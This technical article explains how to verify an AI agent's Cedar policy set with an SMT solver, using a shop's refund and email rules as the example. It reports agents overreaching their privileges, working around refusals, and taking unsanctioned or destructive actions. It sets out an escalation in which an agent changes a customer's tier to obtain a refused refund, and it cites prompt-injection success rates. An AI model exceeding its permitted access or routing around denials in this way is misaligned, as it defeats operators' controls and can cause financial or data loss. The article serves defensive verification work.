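# Checking an AI agent's policy set before deployment: contradictions, privilege escalation, fail-open gaps and redundant rules

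## What an agent's policy set is and what can be wrong with it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software, such as by looking up orders, paying refunds or sending mail. A policy set is the collection of rules that determine which of those actions are allowed. Like any code, the rules can contain mistakes, some of which are hard to see by reading. Checking the policy set before deployment means searching for these mistakes with a method that covers every request the agent could make. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true and, if so, gives an example.

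The idea of checking policies for errors is older than AI agents. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats a formal check for inconsistency and incompleteness as an important part of verifying any access-control policy. Agents have since given cloud companies a reason to sell such checks. In early December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a service called Greenlight in preview. It flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access, then checks each action against the approved rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). It also looks for gaps and for combinations of access that allow something nobody intended, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*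 (Millward, 2026).

### Tool calls and the gateway

The model inside an agent only produces text. To change anything in the world, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `ProcessRefund` with an order number and an amount of 80. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back, and the model then chooses its next step. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* therefore defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

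AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that because the model cannot act on the outside world directly, access checks belong at the point where the surrounding software invokes a tool. Instructions in the model's prompt offer weaker protection because the model can misread them, and because an attacker can plant commands in a web page or a customer's message that the model then obeys (prompt injection). AWS advises treating the model as untrusted.

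The gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It receives each tool call, compares it with the policy set, and forwards or refuses it. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at AWS, pictures the agent in a box whose only hole is the gateway. The environment in which the agent runs blocks all other network traffic, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway. Everything a check of the rules can establish depends on this condition. If the agent also has a password for the refund database and another way to reach it, it can act on the database without the policy set applying.

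AWS's version of this, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, became generally available on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes rules that sit outside the agent's code, attached to a gateway, so that security or compliance staff can change them without changing the agent. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the current rules would refuse in every case.

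### Permit and forbid rules

AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization, meaning decisions about who may do what. Cedar's own term for a single rule is "policy", which invites confusion with the set as a whole; "rule" is the clearer word. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, divide a rule into an effect, a scope and optional conditions. Here is a rule in slightly simplified Cedar that lets an agent refund less than 100 dollars to a customer of the Gold tier:

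```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.tier == "Gold" &&
  context.input.amount < 100
};
```

The effect is the first word, either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in round brackets, can limit the rule to certain principals (who is asking), actions (which tool) and resources (what the action is aimed at). This rule's scope covers any principal and any resource. The condition after `when` can refer to the context, a record that holds the arguments of the call and any circumstances the application supplies, such as the time or the customer's tier. A rule may also have an `unless` clause for exceptions.

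A request therefore has four parts: principal, action, resource and context. The Cedar documentation sets out how the engine reaches a decision. It evaluates every rule against the request, and each evaluation comes out true, false or as an error. Then:

1. If any forbid rule is true, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, the answer is allow.
3. Otherwise the answer is deny.

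The last line is default deny, which means the gateway refuses any request that no rule permits.

The first line makes a forbid override any permit. Someone who writes a forbid doesn't need to know which permits exist or will be added later, because none of them can defeat it. Cedar's designers call such rules guardrails. Someone who writes a permit has no such assurance, because a forbid elsewhere in the set can cancel it entirely, and the permit's own text won't show this. An `unless` clause on a forbid is also easy to misread. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* points out that the clause only limits where the forbid applies and grants nothing. Under "Forbid refunds unless the customer is Platinum", Platinum customers get no refunds until a permit allows them.

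Cedar's engine can evaluate rules in any order and reach the same decision, because the rules have no side effects and never refer to one another. In many firewall configurations, the first matching line decides, so moving a line can change the outcome. According to AWS, Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rule applies. The simplicity of this rule is a large part of why solvers can analyze Cedar at all.

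A rule can fail to evaluate, for example because it refers to missing data. Cedar skips any rule that fails this way. Its designers considered denying every request on which some rule fails, but rejected the idea because an application running well on 100 rules could start refusing everything when someone added a faulty 101st. The engine reports the error alongside its decision, and the application can act on it. Skipping a faulty permit rule can only make the system stricter, but skipping a faulty forbid rule removes a prohibition.

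### A retailer's support agent

An online shop gives its customer-support agent four tools. `LookUpOrder` reads an order. `ProcessRefund` refunds a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. `UpdateCustomer` changes one named field of a customer's record. `SendEmail` sends a message and has an optional recipient-domain argument. Some customers have a tier, Gold or Platinum, stored as a field in their record. The gateway reads the tier from that record whenever the agent requests a refund. Eight rules govern the four tools.

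| Rule | Effect | Tool | Applies when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | permit | LookUpOrder | always |
| R2 | permit | ProcessRefund | the customer is Gold and the amount is under 100 |
| R3 | forbid | ProcessRefund | the customer is Gold or Platinum and the amount is under 500 |
| R4 | permit | ProcessRefund | the customer is Platinum and the amount is at most 1,000 |
| R5 | permit | ProcessRefund | the customer is Platinum and the amount is at most 200 |
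| R6 | permit | UpdateCustomer | the field is anything except email |
| R7 | forbid | SendEmail | the call gives a recipient domain and it is not shop.example |
| R8 | permit | SendEmail | always |

R2 and R3 follow a pair of rules that AWS uses to illustrate conflicts. The shop stores the user's tier in a database field, whereas AWS's retailer gets it from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter.

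Running a few requests through Cedar's three steps gives these results:

| Request | Permits that match | Forbids that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 600 dollars to a Platinum customer | R4 | none | allow |
| Refund 1,200 dollars to a Platinum customer | none | none | deny, by default |
| Refund 50 dollars to a Gold customer | R2 | R3 | deny |
| Send mail to an address at shop.example | R8 | none | allow |
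| Send mail to an address at partner.example | R8 | R7 | deny |
| Change a customer's email field | none | none | deny, by default |

Most of this looks like what a shop would want. The third row does not.

### Four defects

**Contradiction.** A policy set contains a contradiction when a rule can never take effect, either because its own conditions exclude one another or because rules of the opposite effect cover every request it addresses. For example, R3 cancels R2. Any refund under 100 dollars is also under 500, so whenever R2 permits a refund to a Gold customer, R3 forbids it, and the forbid takes precedence. R2 is a dead rule: it reads sensibly but never affects a decision. Rules with opposite effects can overlap without being defective. R8 permits use of the tool, and R7 makes an intended exception for some messages. The simplest contradictions occur within one rule. AWS gives the example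 of a refund permit that requires the customer's tier to equal both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or".

A contradiction between rules has no single location. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool* notes that a fault may come from the interaction between one rule's grant and another's denial, which makes its source hard to find. In the shop example, logic can show that R2 is dead, but deciding whether the mistake is in R2 or R3 requires knowing what the shop intended.

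A rule is **redundant** if removing it changes no decision. R5 adds nothing to R4, because every Platinum refund of at most 200 dollars is also at most 1,000. Every dead rule, including R2, is also redundant by this definition, but the two cases feel different to an author because R2 fails to do what someone wanted, while R5 repeats another rule. The repetition is harmless at first but can cause harm when other rules change. Suppose the shop withdraws R3 and later, worried about fraud, lowers the ceiling in R4 to 100 dollars. Platinum customers can still get 200 dollars because everybody forgot about R5.

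A **fail-open gap** lets through a request that the rules ought to stop, because data is missing, an error occurs or the rules do not cover the situation. R7 applies only when the call gives a recipient domain. If the agent leaves that argument out, R7 evaluates to false and R8 permits the message. Default deny does not stop the message, because a rule permits the call. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, describes the same fault in a version of its rules for AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Prohibitions evaluated to false whenever the argument they read was absent, so a wrongly bound prohibition never fired and the call went ahead.

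**Privilege escalation.** An agent escalates its privileges when it gains access that nobody meant it to have. In a policy set, this typically happens through a series of steps that the rules permit individually. For example, R6 protects the email field but leaves every other field open, including the tier. When a Gold customer asks for an 800-dollar refund, the gateway refuses it because no rule permits it. The agent then calls `UpdateCustomer` to set the tier to Platinum, which R6 permits, and requests the refund again. R4 now permits it, and R3 does not apply to amounts of 500 dollars or more, so the refund goes through.

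*NOMOS* measures how often drafted rules contain a narrower kind of error than the four defects. It extracts candidate rules from a written policy and checks them against the tools' published names and arguments. This check led it to repair or reject 29 of 79 candidates (37%) for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 (13%) for a retailer's. The check uses no solver and would pass both R2 and R3, so these figures don't measure how common the four defects are. They do suggest that a first draft deserves suspicion, particularly when software wrote it.

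### Before deployment and at run time

When the shop's agent is working, the gateway takes one request at a time and decides whether the rules allow it. It can do this without error even if the policy set is bad. For example, it applies R3 correctly when it refuses the Gold customer's 50-dollar refund. A check before deployment examines the rules themselves, across all possible requests, to find out things like whether R2 ever succeeds in permitting a refund, or whether any message to an outside address gets through.

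Oracle makes this distinction in a reference architecture for agents that manage cloud resources. An analysis component examines the rules offline for conflicts, unreachable rules, missing cases and redundancy, while a decision engine returns allow or deny for each proposed action at run time. The distinction is familiar to programming-language researchers. *Agents as Software* (2026) classifies the offline analysis as static analysis, which examines what exists before the agent runs, and lists prompts, tool schemas and workflow structure alongside policies as things to examine.

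AWS analyzes policies at two points. The first is while someone is drafting a rule, often by describing it in English for a language model to translate. Software compares the draft with a schema, which declares the tools and arguments that exist. It then looks for the problems listed in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*: rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The second point is when someone attaches the policy set to a gateway. The analysis then covers the whole set, and if it finds conflicting or redundant rules, the operation fails with a description of the problem. The shop needs this second analysis because R2 permits some refunds and R3 forbids some, and neither rule looks odd until they are analyzed together.

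A policy can be written before an agent runs and still go unchecked. *Sapien* (2026) presents a research system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent begins, and an enforcer then compares every proposed call with that policy. A mistake in the generated policy would be enforced unless something checked the policy first.

The familiar way to check rules is with a test suite, a list of sample requests and the decision each should get. Tests are useful, and one that requests a 50-dollar refund for a Gold customer would expose the shop's first defect, because the rules deny a refund they should allow. *Machine Learning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Hu, 2021) identifies choosing the requests as the central difficulty of testing access rules, since together they would have to uncover every fault. A refund amount can be any whole number from 1 up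 and a recipient domain can be any string, so no suite can try them all.

In an example from AWS's documentation, refunds must be 500 dollars or less, but the rule's condition is `amount < 500`. Tests at 50, 300 and 900 dollars all give the expected result. Only a test at exactly 500 shows that the rule refuses a refund the requirement allows. A careful tester would probably catch this, because testers know to try boundaries. They are less likely to find the missing domain in R7, because a person inventing sample emails will naturally give each one a recipient.

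Better-chosen test requests would not be enough to establish the other two defects, redundancy and escalation. R5 is redundant only if the decisions with and without it are the same for every request, and a thousand tests that agree make this plausible but don't prove it. Tests of single requests can't detect escalation because the problem is the sequence of the tier change and the refund, each of which gets the decision the rules prescribe.

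*ToolGuardian* (2026), which reports on a system of logical rules for vetting agents' tools, notes the same limit in its evaluation. Rules that always give the same answer to the same input can still give the wrong one, and good results on labelled cases do not establish that the rules are complete for all tools and workflows. The paper recommends more varied tests, including scenarios by independent authors, and formal invariants for the critical properties. An invariant is a statement, written separately from the rules, that must hold for every request.

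A solver can find two of the four defects, R2 and R5, from the rules alone, because whether a rule ever matters depends only on the rules. Finding the other two, R7 and R6, also requires invariants. A message without a recipient domain is a gap only because the shop wants its agent's mail to stay in-house, and a change of tier is an escalation only because the shop never meant the agent to decide who is Platinum. None of the eight rules states either intention, so somebody has to write both down as invariants before a solver can look for requests that violate them.

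## Why an agent's larger action space raises the stakes

If the shop's eight rules governed a human clerk or an ordinary refund program, most of their defects would do little harm. R6 would let a clerk change a customer's tier, but clerks know their job doesn't include promoting people to Platinum. A refund program changes only the fields it was programmed to change. An agent has no fixed program, and its model may misjudge what the job includes, so the rules must do more to limit what it does.

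*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), similarly contrasts agents with conventional distributed software, in which the code fixes which calls can follow which. An agent gets a goal and works out its calls as it goes, based on a context that mixes instructions with retrieved text. Two routes to the same goal may touch different resources, so nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions a task will need.

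The agent also fills in the arguments. A web form for sending the shop's mail would always supply the recipient domain, but the agent can leave it out and so avoid R7.

### Counting the possible sequences

An agent's action space is the set of things it could do. An agent that makes *k* calls with *n* tools can produce *n*^*k* different sequences, ignoring differences in the arguments passed to each tool. For ten calls and the shop's four tools, that is 4^10, or about 1 million. With 50 tools it is 50^10, or about 98 quadrillion. A test suite that ran a million of those sequences every second would need roughly 3,100 years to finish.

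There are too many sequences to test them all, but their number is a poor measure of danger. Cedar decides each request separately, so the order of calls matters only when one call changes data that a later decision depends on. Ten order lookups in a row, for example, test the same rule ten times. About three quarters of the shop's million sequences contain a customer update with a refund somewhere after it, so a tester would soon try that order. Most of the difficulty is in finding the arguments that cause trouble, because the update must set the tier to Platinum and the refund must be between 500 and 1,000 dollars.

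A long list of tools does not create exposure by itself either. If the shop connects 46 more tools and writes no rules for them, default deny refuses every call to them, and the agent can do exactly what it could do before. Exposure depends on how many requests the rules permit, so one careless permit that covers all 50 tools matters more than the number of tools.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks in eight areas involving private data and scored whether they retrieved more than the user's request required. All seven did, and the excess grew less than proportionally as the researchers added tools. The excess depended most on how specific the request was. The setting that controls randomness in a model's output had little effect, so the excess does not seem to be due to chance.

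### Do agents use access they don't need?

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use broader privileges than a task needs. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios had a task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. Any of the six could complete the task. An agent overreached if it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The spread suggests that this behavior depends heavily on the model, and newer models have appeared since the study.

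The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35. An agent that chooses narrow tools when they work may therefore switch to broader ones after a temporary fault.

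Some of the overreach comes from ordinary misjudgment. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that measures excess privilege without any attacker, found that models respond to a request about several items by using a tool with access to all of them, when using a narrower tool repeatedly would be enough. Phone agents make a similar choice when an app requests a permission during a task. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), four models granted 21% to 64% of the higher-risk requests.

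Refusals add to the problem because agents often try to work around them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies permission. This is often useful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. But the same persistence makes an agent that is refused an 800-dollar refund more likely to find the open tier field.

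The measurements don't show that agents find spare permissions more often than people do, because they only compare models with other models. Nobody gave a group of employees the same six tools and counted how often they picked a broad one, and people also take shortcuts. The better-supported claim is that an agent that overreaches as rarely per call as a careful clerk will still do so more often in a day if it makes many more calls.

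### Why people can't review every call

The blog post *Where the check lives* (2026), written by an AI agent, gives an extreme example of that volume. It summarizes an incident report by the research group Epoch AI, in which 40 agents received an impossible task and instructions never to stop. They made 36,411 calls to a decoy service in three hours. That is about five calls a minute per agent, or more than three a second for anyone monitoring all 40.

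Ordinary use is calmer but still produces too many approval requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 went beyond the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it can act freely. According to Trębacz and colleagues, manual approval would have interrupted somebody for each of the 720. An automated reviewer rejected seven of them.

People who see many harmless prompts stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial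 to judge.

An Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) stopped it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese press account of the data. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the result to justify making the classifier the default, but the testers' low rate fits other evidence.

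Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game about approving an agent's commands. The average player missed a third of the threats, despite knowing the game was a test and threats were common. Players missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands and 35% of commands to access things like stored credentials. In code review, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code, and their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% with experience. Better code might explain part of that rise.

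Tired users add broad rules to policy sets. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, according to the same Chinese account. Of those users, 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. OpenAI found the same habit among a "sizable minority" of its own staff using Codex. These rules grant excess permissions, and the users who wrote them probably thought they were approving much less.

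NVIDIA has built a policy check into OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents, partly in response to this problem. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, a note from the OpenShell research team, Watson (2026) says that permission review stops working at the scale agents operate on, and proposes using formal methods to reason about permission changes in long-running agents. The resulting component, a policy prover, checks whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling set by the organization (NVIDIA, 2026). People then have to agree on the ceiling, which is less work than judging every command.

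### Treating the model as untrusted

Current agents with powerful tools resist prompt injection poorly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) connected agents to 122 sensitive tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data, and ran 50 attempts to hijack the agents' privileges. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that decide one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that plan first. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers routinely got past defenses that relied on prompts or on a second model acting as judge. Missing access control was one of four failures they found repeatedly.

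Treating the model as untrusted means assuming it could make any call. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds a formal method on this assumption. It models the AI as able to produce any action the surrounding software can represent, and requires the software to enforce its limits against all of them. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the model's intentions or training. A solver works under the same assumption, since its analysis doesn't account for how likely the agent is to make a given request.

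Brooker illustrates the benefit with refunds. If the gateway limits each refund to the purchase price and allows one refund per order, the shop can work out the most it could lose without predicting the next kind of prompt injection.

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* points out a drawback of this assumption, which is that a fully adversarial model can produce attack paths that no real AI would follow, and these are hard to tell from genuine flaws. The objection is stronger for long sequences of events than for single requests, because an agent may leave out an optional argument without any elaborate attack.

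### Which harms better rules could prevent

Several incidents in 2026 involved calls that nothing prohibited. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) stresses that the agents did not have to escape their test environment, because it gave them more access than intended. In April, a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with one call to a cloud provider (Lambert, 2026, *Ensuring proper AI security controls*).

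A check before deployment could plausibly have helped in both cases. A solver comparing the invariant "This agent never deletes production data" with the agent's permissions would have returned the deletion call as a counterexample. That would have worked only if somebody had written the invariant down and the call had gone through a gateway. Bhushan also cites an OpenAI report on models that got around isolation controls during research evaluations, which no analysis of the rules would have stopped.

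Rules can also work exactly as written and still achieve very little. *Where the check lives* summarizes tests of CapScope, a permission system from Peking University that gives each agent only the permissions its part of the task seems to need. The researchers planted malicious instructions in code repositories and measured how often the agent carried them out. It did so in 47 of 75 runs with no policy, and in 46 with a conventional list of forbidden files and commands. The list made little difference because the attacks used ordinary operations that it didn't mention, and a list can have this gap even if it contains no contradictions or redundant rules. CapScope cut the number to 3 but increased the average run time from 145 seconds to 316.

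Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't prevent the harm it can do with access it needs. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. At the shop, a Platinum customer might invent a story about a broken kettle and talk the agent into a 600-dollar refund. R4 deliberately permits refunds of that size because honest Platinum customers need them, and a solver can't determine whether the kettle was broken. The shop could lower the limit or have a person approve refunds above 500 dollars. Requiring approval only above that amount fits the advice in Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* to reserve approvals for decisions that warrant them.

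## Putting the policy set into a form a solver can check

An SMT solver takes logical formulas as input, so a program must first translate the policy set into them. The translation has to produce the same decision as the gateway for every request. If the formula forbids a refund that the gateway would let through, the solver can prove the shop safe when it isn't. How closely the translation can match the gateway depends largely on the language the rules are written in.

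### Choosing a policy language

AWS's older policy language, used by its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service, controls access to AWS's own resources. An IAM policy is a list of statements that allow or deny access, and a deny overrides an allow, as in Cedar. Each statement names principals, actions and resources as text, in which `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for exactly one. Conditions can compare text, numbers, dates and network addresses. The language has no loops or arithmetic, according to *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues.

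Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA). Egan's *OPA vs Cedar (Cedar Agent and OPAL)*, an article from the company that created OPA, describes OPA as a general-purpose engine with several uses, including authorization. Rego builds on Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and can search through nested data. It has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so policy authors invent their own ways of combining rules. Cutler and colleagues expect an analyzer for Rego to be difficult to build, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Their argument applies to the language as a whole, so a tool could still analyze policies that use only a simple part of it.

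Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is designed for writing short conditions inside other software. A CEL expression takes inputs and returns a value, and the surrounding program acts on that value. CEL has no general loops, but it can test every element of a list, for example to check that each recipient of an email is at shop.example. Because the list could have any length, a verifier must either cap the length or use a formula containing "for all", which a solver can't always decide.

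| Language | Designed for | What it can express | What a solver can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | access to AWS resources | text patterns, comparisons of numbers, dates and addresses | any comparison of two policies in principle, though some text patterns are very slow |
| Rego | policies of many kinds | searches through data, custom ways to combine rules | no general method for the whole language |
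| CEL | conditions inside other programs | tests on each element of a list | most conditions without list tests; list tests need a length limit or "for all" |
| Cedar | authorization in applications | attributes, groups, membership of sets | any comparison of two sets of type-checked rules |

Cedar can test whether one set contains another, but it can't apply an arbitrary test to each element. It has no general loops, so evaluating a rule always ends. Leaving out loops also helps the solver, because each operator in a rule then becomes a fixed piece of formula. A loop over the items in an order would need a copy of its body for every item, and the number of items isn't known in advance.

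The restriction means that Cedar can't add up the items in an order. If the shop wanted a rule about an order's total price, its own software would have to compute the total and pass it to the gateway, and a check of the rules would not catch a mistake in that sum. The restriction seems tolerable for ordinary permissions, since Cutler and colleagues were able to translate every policy in a collection of sample IAM policies into Cedar by hand fairly directly.

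Cedar's designers also timed the engines on three example applications, where Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. They wrote the Rego versions themselves, and a Rego specialist might have narrowed the gap. Speed is a weak reason to choose Cedar for an agent, because Rego's median time in the file-sharing example stayed below a millisecond, and a language model takes much longer than that to write a tool call.

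NVIDIA describes the permissions in OpenShell, its software for running agents, as a policy in YAML, a plain format for configuration files. In November 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gave three reasons for OpenShell's switch to Cedar: a solver can decide comparisons between policies, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, which take earlier events into account.

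The comparisons matter because OpenShell's policy prover must check whether an agent's permissions stay under a ceiling. Watson had already described how to encode OpenShell's own policy format as logic, but Cedar comes with a translation that its developers have proved correct. The options differ less in openness, since the open-source foundation CNCF (2026) hosts both Cedar and OPA and accepted OpenShell as an early-stage project the day after Raman's post.

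### Generating a schema from the tool descriptions

A Cedar schema declares what requests can look like. For an agent, most of this information already exists in the tool descriptions, which list each tool's name and arguments so that the model can write valid calls. A program can convert them mechanically. Each tool becomes an action, and each argument becomes a field in the context with a matching type: `Long` for a whole number, `String` for text. A question mark goes after any argument the description doesn't require. The shop then adds whatever the gateway supplies, in this case the customer's tier. Two of its tools might come out like this:

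```
entity Agent;
entity Shop;

action ProcessRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Shop],
  context: {
    tier?: String,
    input: { order: String, amount: Long }
  }
};

action SendEmail appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Shop],
  context: {
    input: { body: String, domain?: String }
  }
};
```

The conversion loses some detail. The refund tool has a minimum of $1, but `Long` allows any 64-bit whole number, including negative ones. The tier can be any text, even though the shop has only two tiers.

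Cedar's validator then type-checks the rules against the schema. It rejects misspelled fields, such as `amuont`, comparisons between an amount and text, and any rule that reads an optional field without checking that the field is there. R2, in the simplified form shown earlier, fails the last check because `context.tier == "Gold"` reads a tier that some customers don't have. The author has to write `context has tier && context.tier == "Gold"`.

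The validator avoids false alarms by checking each rule separately for every action in the schema. For example, R2 reads an amount, but `SendEmail` has none. When the validator checks R2 for `SendEmail`, the rule's scope is certain to be false, so the validator ignores the rest of the rule and doesn't report the missing amount. If a rule is certain to be false for every action, the validator warns that it can never apply.

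Some errors get past type-checking. The sum of two very large numbers can exceed the 64-bit limit, which makes the rule fail when the gateway evaluates it. A rule can also fail because it reads the attributes of an entity missing from the data. Other rules pass the validator and evaluate without error but are still wrong. R7 checks that a recipient domain is present before reading it, as the validator requires, but messages without a domain still get through.

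### Turning R2 and R3 into a formula

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates the type-checked rules. It starts by declaring the parts of the request as unknowns. For a refund under R2 and R3, the relevant ones are the tier and the amount. Each rule then becomes a statement about those unknowns, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

- R2 = (tier = Gold) ∧ (amount < 100)
- R3 = (tier = Gold ∨ tier = Platinum) ∧ (amount < 500)

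Next, the compiler adds Cedar's authorization rule: the gateway allows a request if at least one permit is true and no forbid is true. If R2 and R3 were the shop's only refund rules, this would give

allowed = R2 ∧ ¬R3

In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, a simplified version looks like this:

```
(declare-const tier String)
(declare-const amount (_ BitVec 64))

(define-fun R2 () Bool
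  (and (= tier "Gold")
       (bvslt amount (_ bv100 64))))

(define-fun R3 () Bool
  (and (or (= tier "Gold") (= tier "Platinum"))
       (bvslt amount (_ bv500 64))))

(assert (bvsge amount (_ bv1 64)))
(assert (and R2 (not R3)))
(check-sat)
```

`BitVec 64` is a 64-bit number, `bvslt` means "less than" and `bvsge` means "at least". The first `assert` restores the $1 minimum missing from the schema. Without it, the solver could answer some queries with a refund of minus 40 dollars, which the schema permits but the tool would reject. The second `assert` requires the request to be allowed, and `check-sat` checks whether any tier and amount meet both requirements.

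The solver returns `unsat`, meaning that none do, which confirms that R3 cancels R2. For a Gold customer, the formula would need an amount that is both under 100 and at least 500. The result covers every possible tier and amount without the solver having to list them.

Adding R4, which permits refunds of up to 1,000 dollars to Platinum customers, changes the formula to

allowed = (R2 ∨ R4) ∧ ¬R3

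Now the solver returns `sat` and a model, which is a set of values that make the formula true. The model might be a tier of Platinum and an amount of 500, but any amount from 500 to 1,000 would work, and the solver does not select for typical values. A developer can turn the values back into a refund request and run it through the gateway to see the same result.

The real translation also tracks errors. The formula counts a rule only if it evaluates to true, so a forbid rule that hits an error doesn't block the request, just as at the gateway.

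### Unknown entities and groups

The refund example involves only text and numbers, but rules can also refer to stored entities and the groups they belong to. If the shop had many agents organized into teams, a rule could permit refunds when `principal in Team::"Refunds"`. Nobody knows before deployment which agents and teams will exist, so the solver has to consider every possible arrangement.

The compiler handles this with uninterpreted functions, which the solver can define in any way that always gives the same output for the same input. One function maps each agent to its attributes, and another maps it to the teams above it. Any solution the solver finds therefore includes both a request and a small invented database of these attributes and teams.

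But a solver with complete freedom could produce an impossible database. Cutler and colleagues describe a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. Cedar doesn't allow cycles among groups, so this condition can never be true. An unconstrained solver would satisfy it anyway by placing each team inside the other, and the developer would get a false alarm.

Two general laws would prevent this: no team is its own ancestor, and if B is an ancestor of A, all of B's ancestors are ancestors of A. But a law about all teams needs a quantifier ("for all"), and quantifiers over an unlimited number of teams can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown".

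Cedar's designers avoided quantifiers by observing that a rule can look at only a limited number of entities, which they call its footprint. It is enough for the laws to hold for those. In the example the footprint is A and B. Writing anc(A) for the ancestors of A, the compiler adds these constraints:

- A is not in anc(A), and B is not in anc(B).
- If B is in anc(A), then anc(A) includes all of anc(B).
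- If A is in anc(B), then anc(B) includes all of anc(A).

If teams A and B are each in the other, then A is in anc(B). Because anc(A) includes all of anc(B), A is also in anc(A). The first constraint rules that out, so the solver correctly returns `unsat`.

The solver can still create a cycle among entities outside the footprint. Such a cycle doesn't affect the logic, but it would make the invented database invalid. Torlak (2026) gives an example from an online learning platform, where the solver made the course category "All" its own ancestor. *SymCert*, the paper's framework for building verified analyses of Cedar rules, repairs such answers by keeping the solver's groups for entities in the footprint and giving every other entity no ancestors. It then keeps only the finite number of entities that the rules, the request or the solver's answer mention. The result is a counterexample, a request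 with valid data that violates the property.

### Five queries

AWS has an internal service for analyzing Cedar rules, and Torlak used SymCert to model and verify five of its queries. Each query takes one or two policy sets, and a set can be a single rule. The solver searches for a request that breaks the property being checked, and if it finds none, the property holds.

| Query | Property | What would break it | Example from the shop |
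|---|---|---|---|
| Denies all | the set allows no request | a request it allows | R2 and R3 together deny all refunds |
| Allows all | the set allows every request | a request it denies | R1 allows all order lookups |
| Implies | the second set allows everything the first allows | a request only the first allows | R5 implies R4 |
| Equivalent | both sets allow the same requests | a request only one allows | the eight rules with and without R5 |
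| Disjoint | no request is allowed by both sets | a request both allow | R2 and R4 |

R5 implies R4, but R4 does not imply R5. The solver could show the second point with a Platinum refund of 201 dollars. These answers concern the permits alone, before R3 has any effect.

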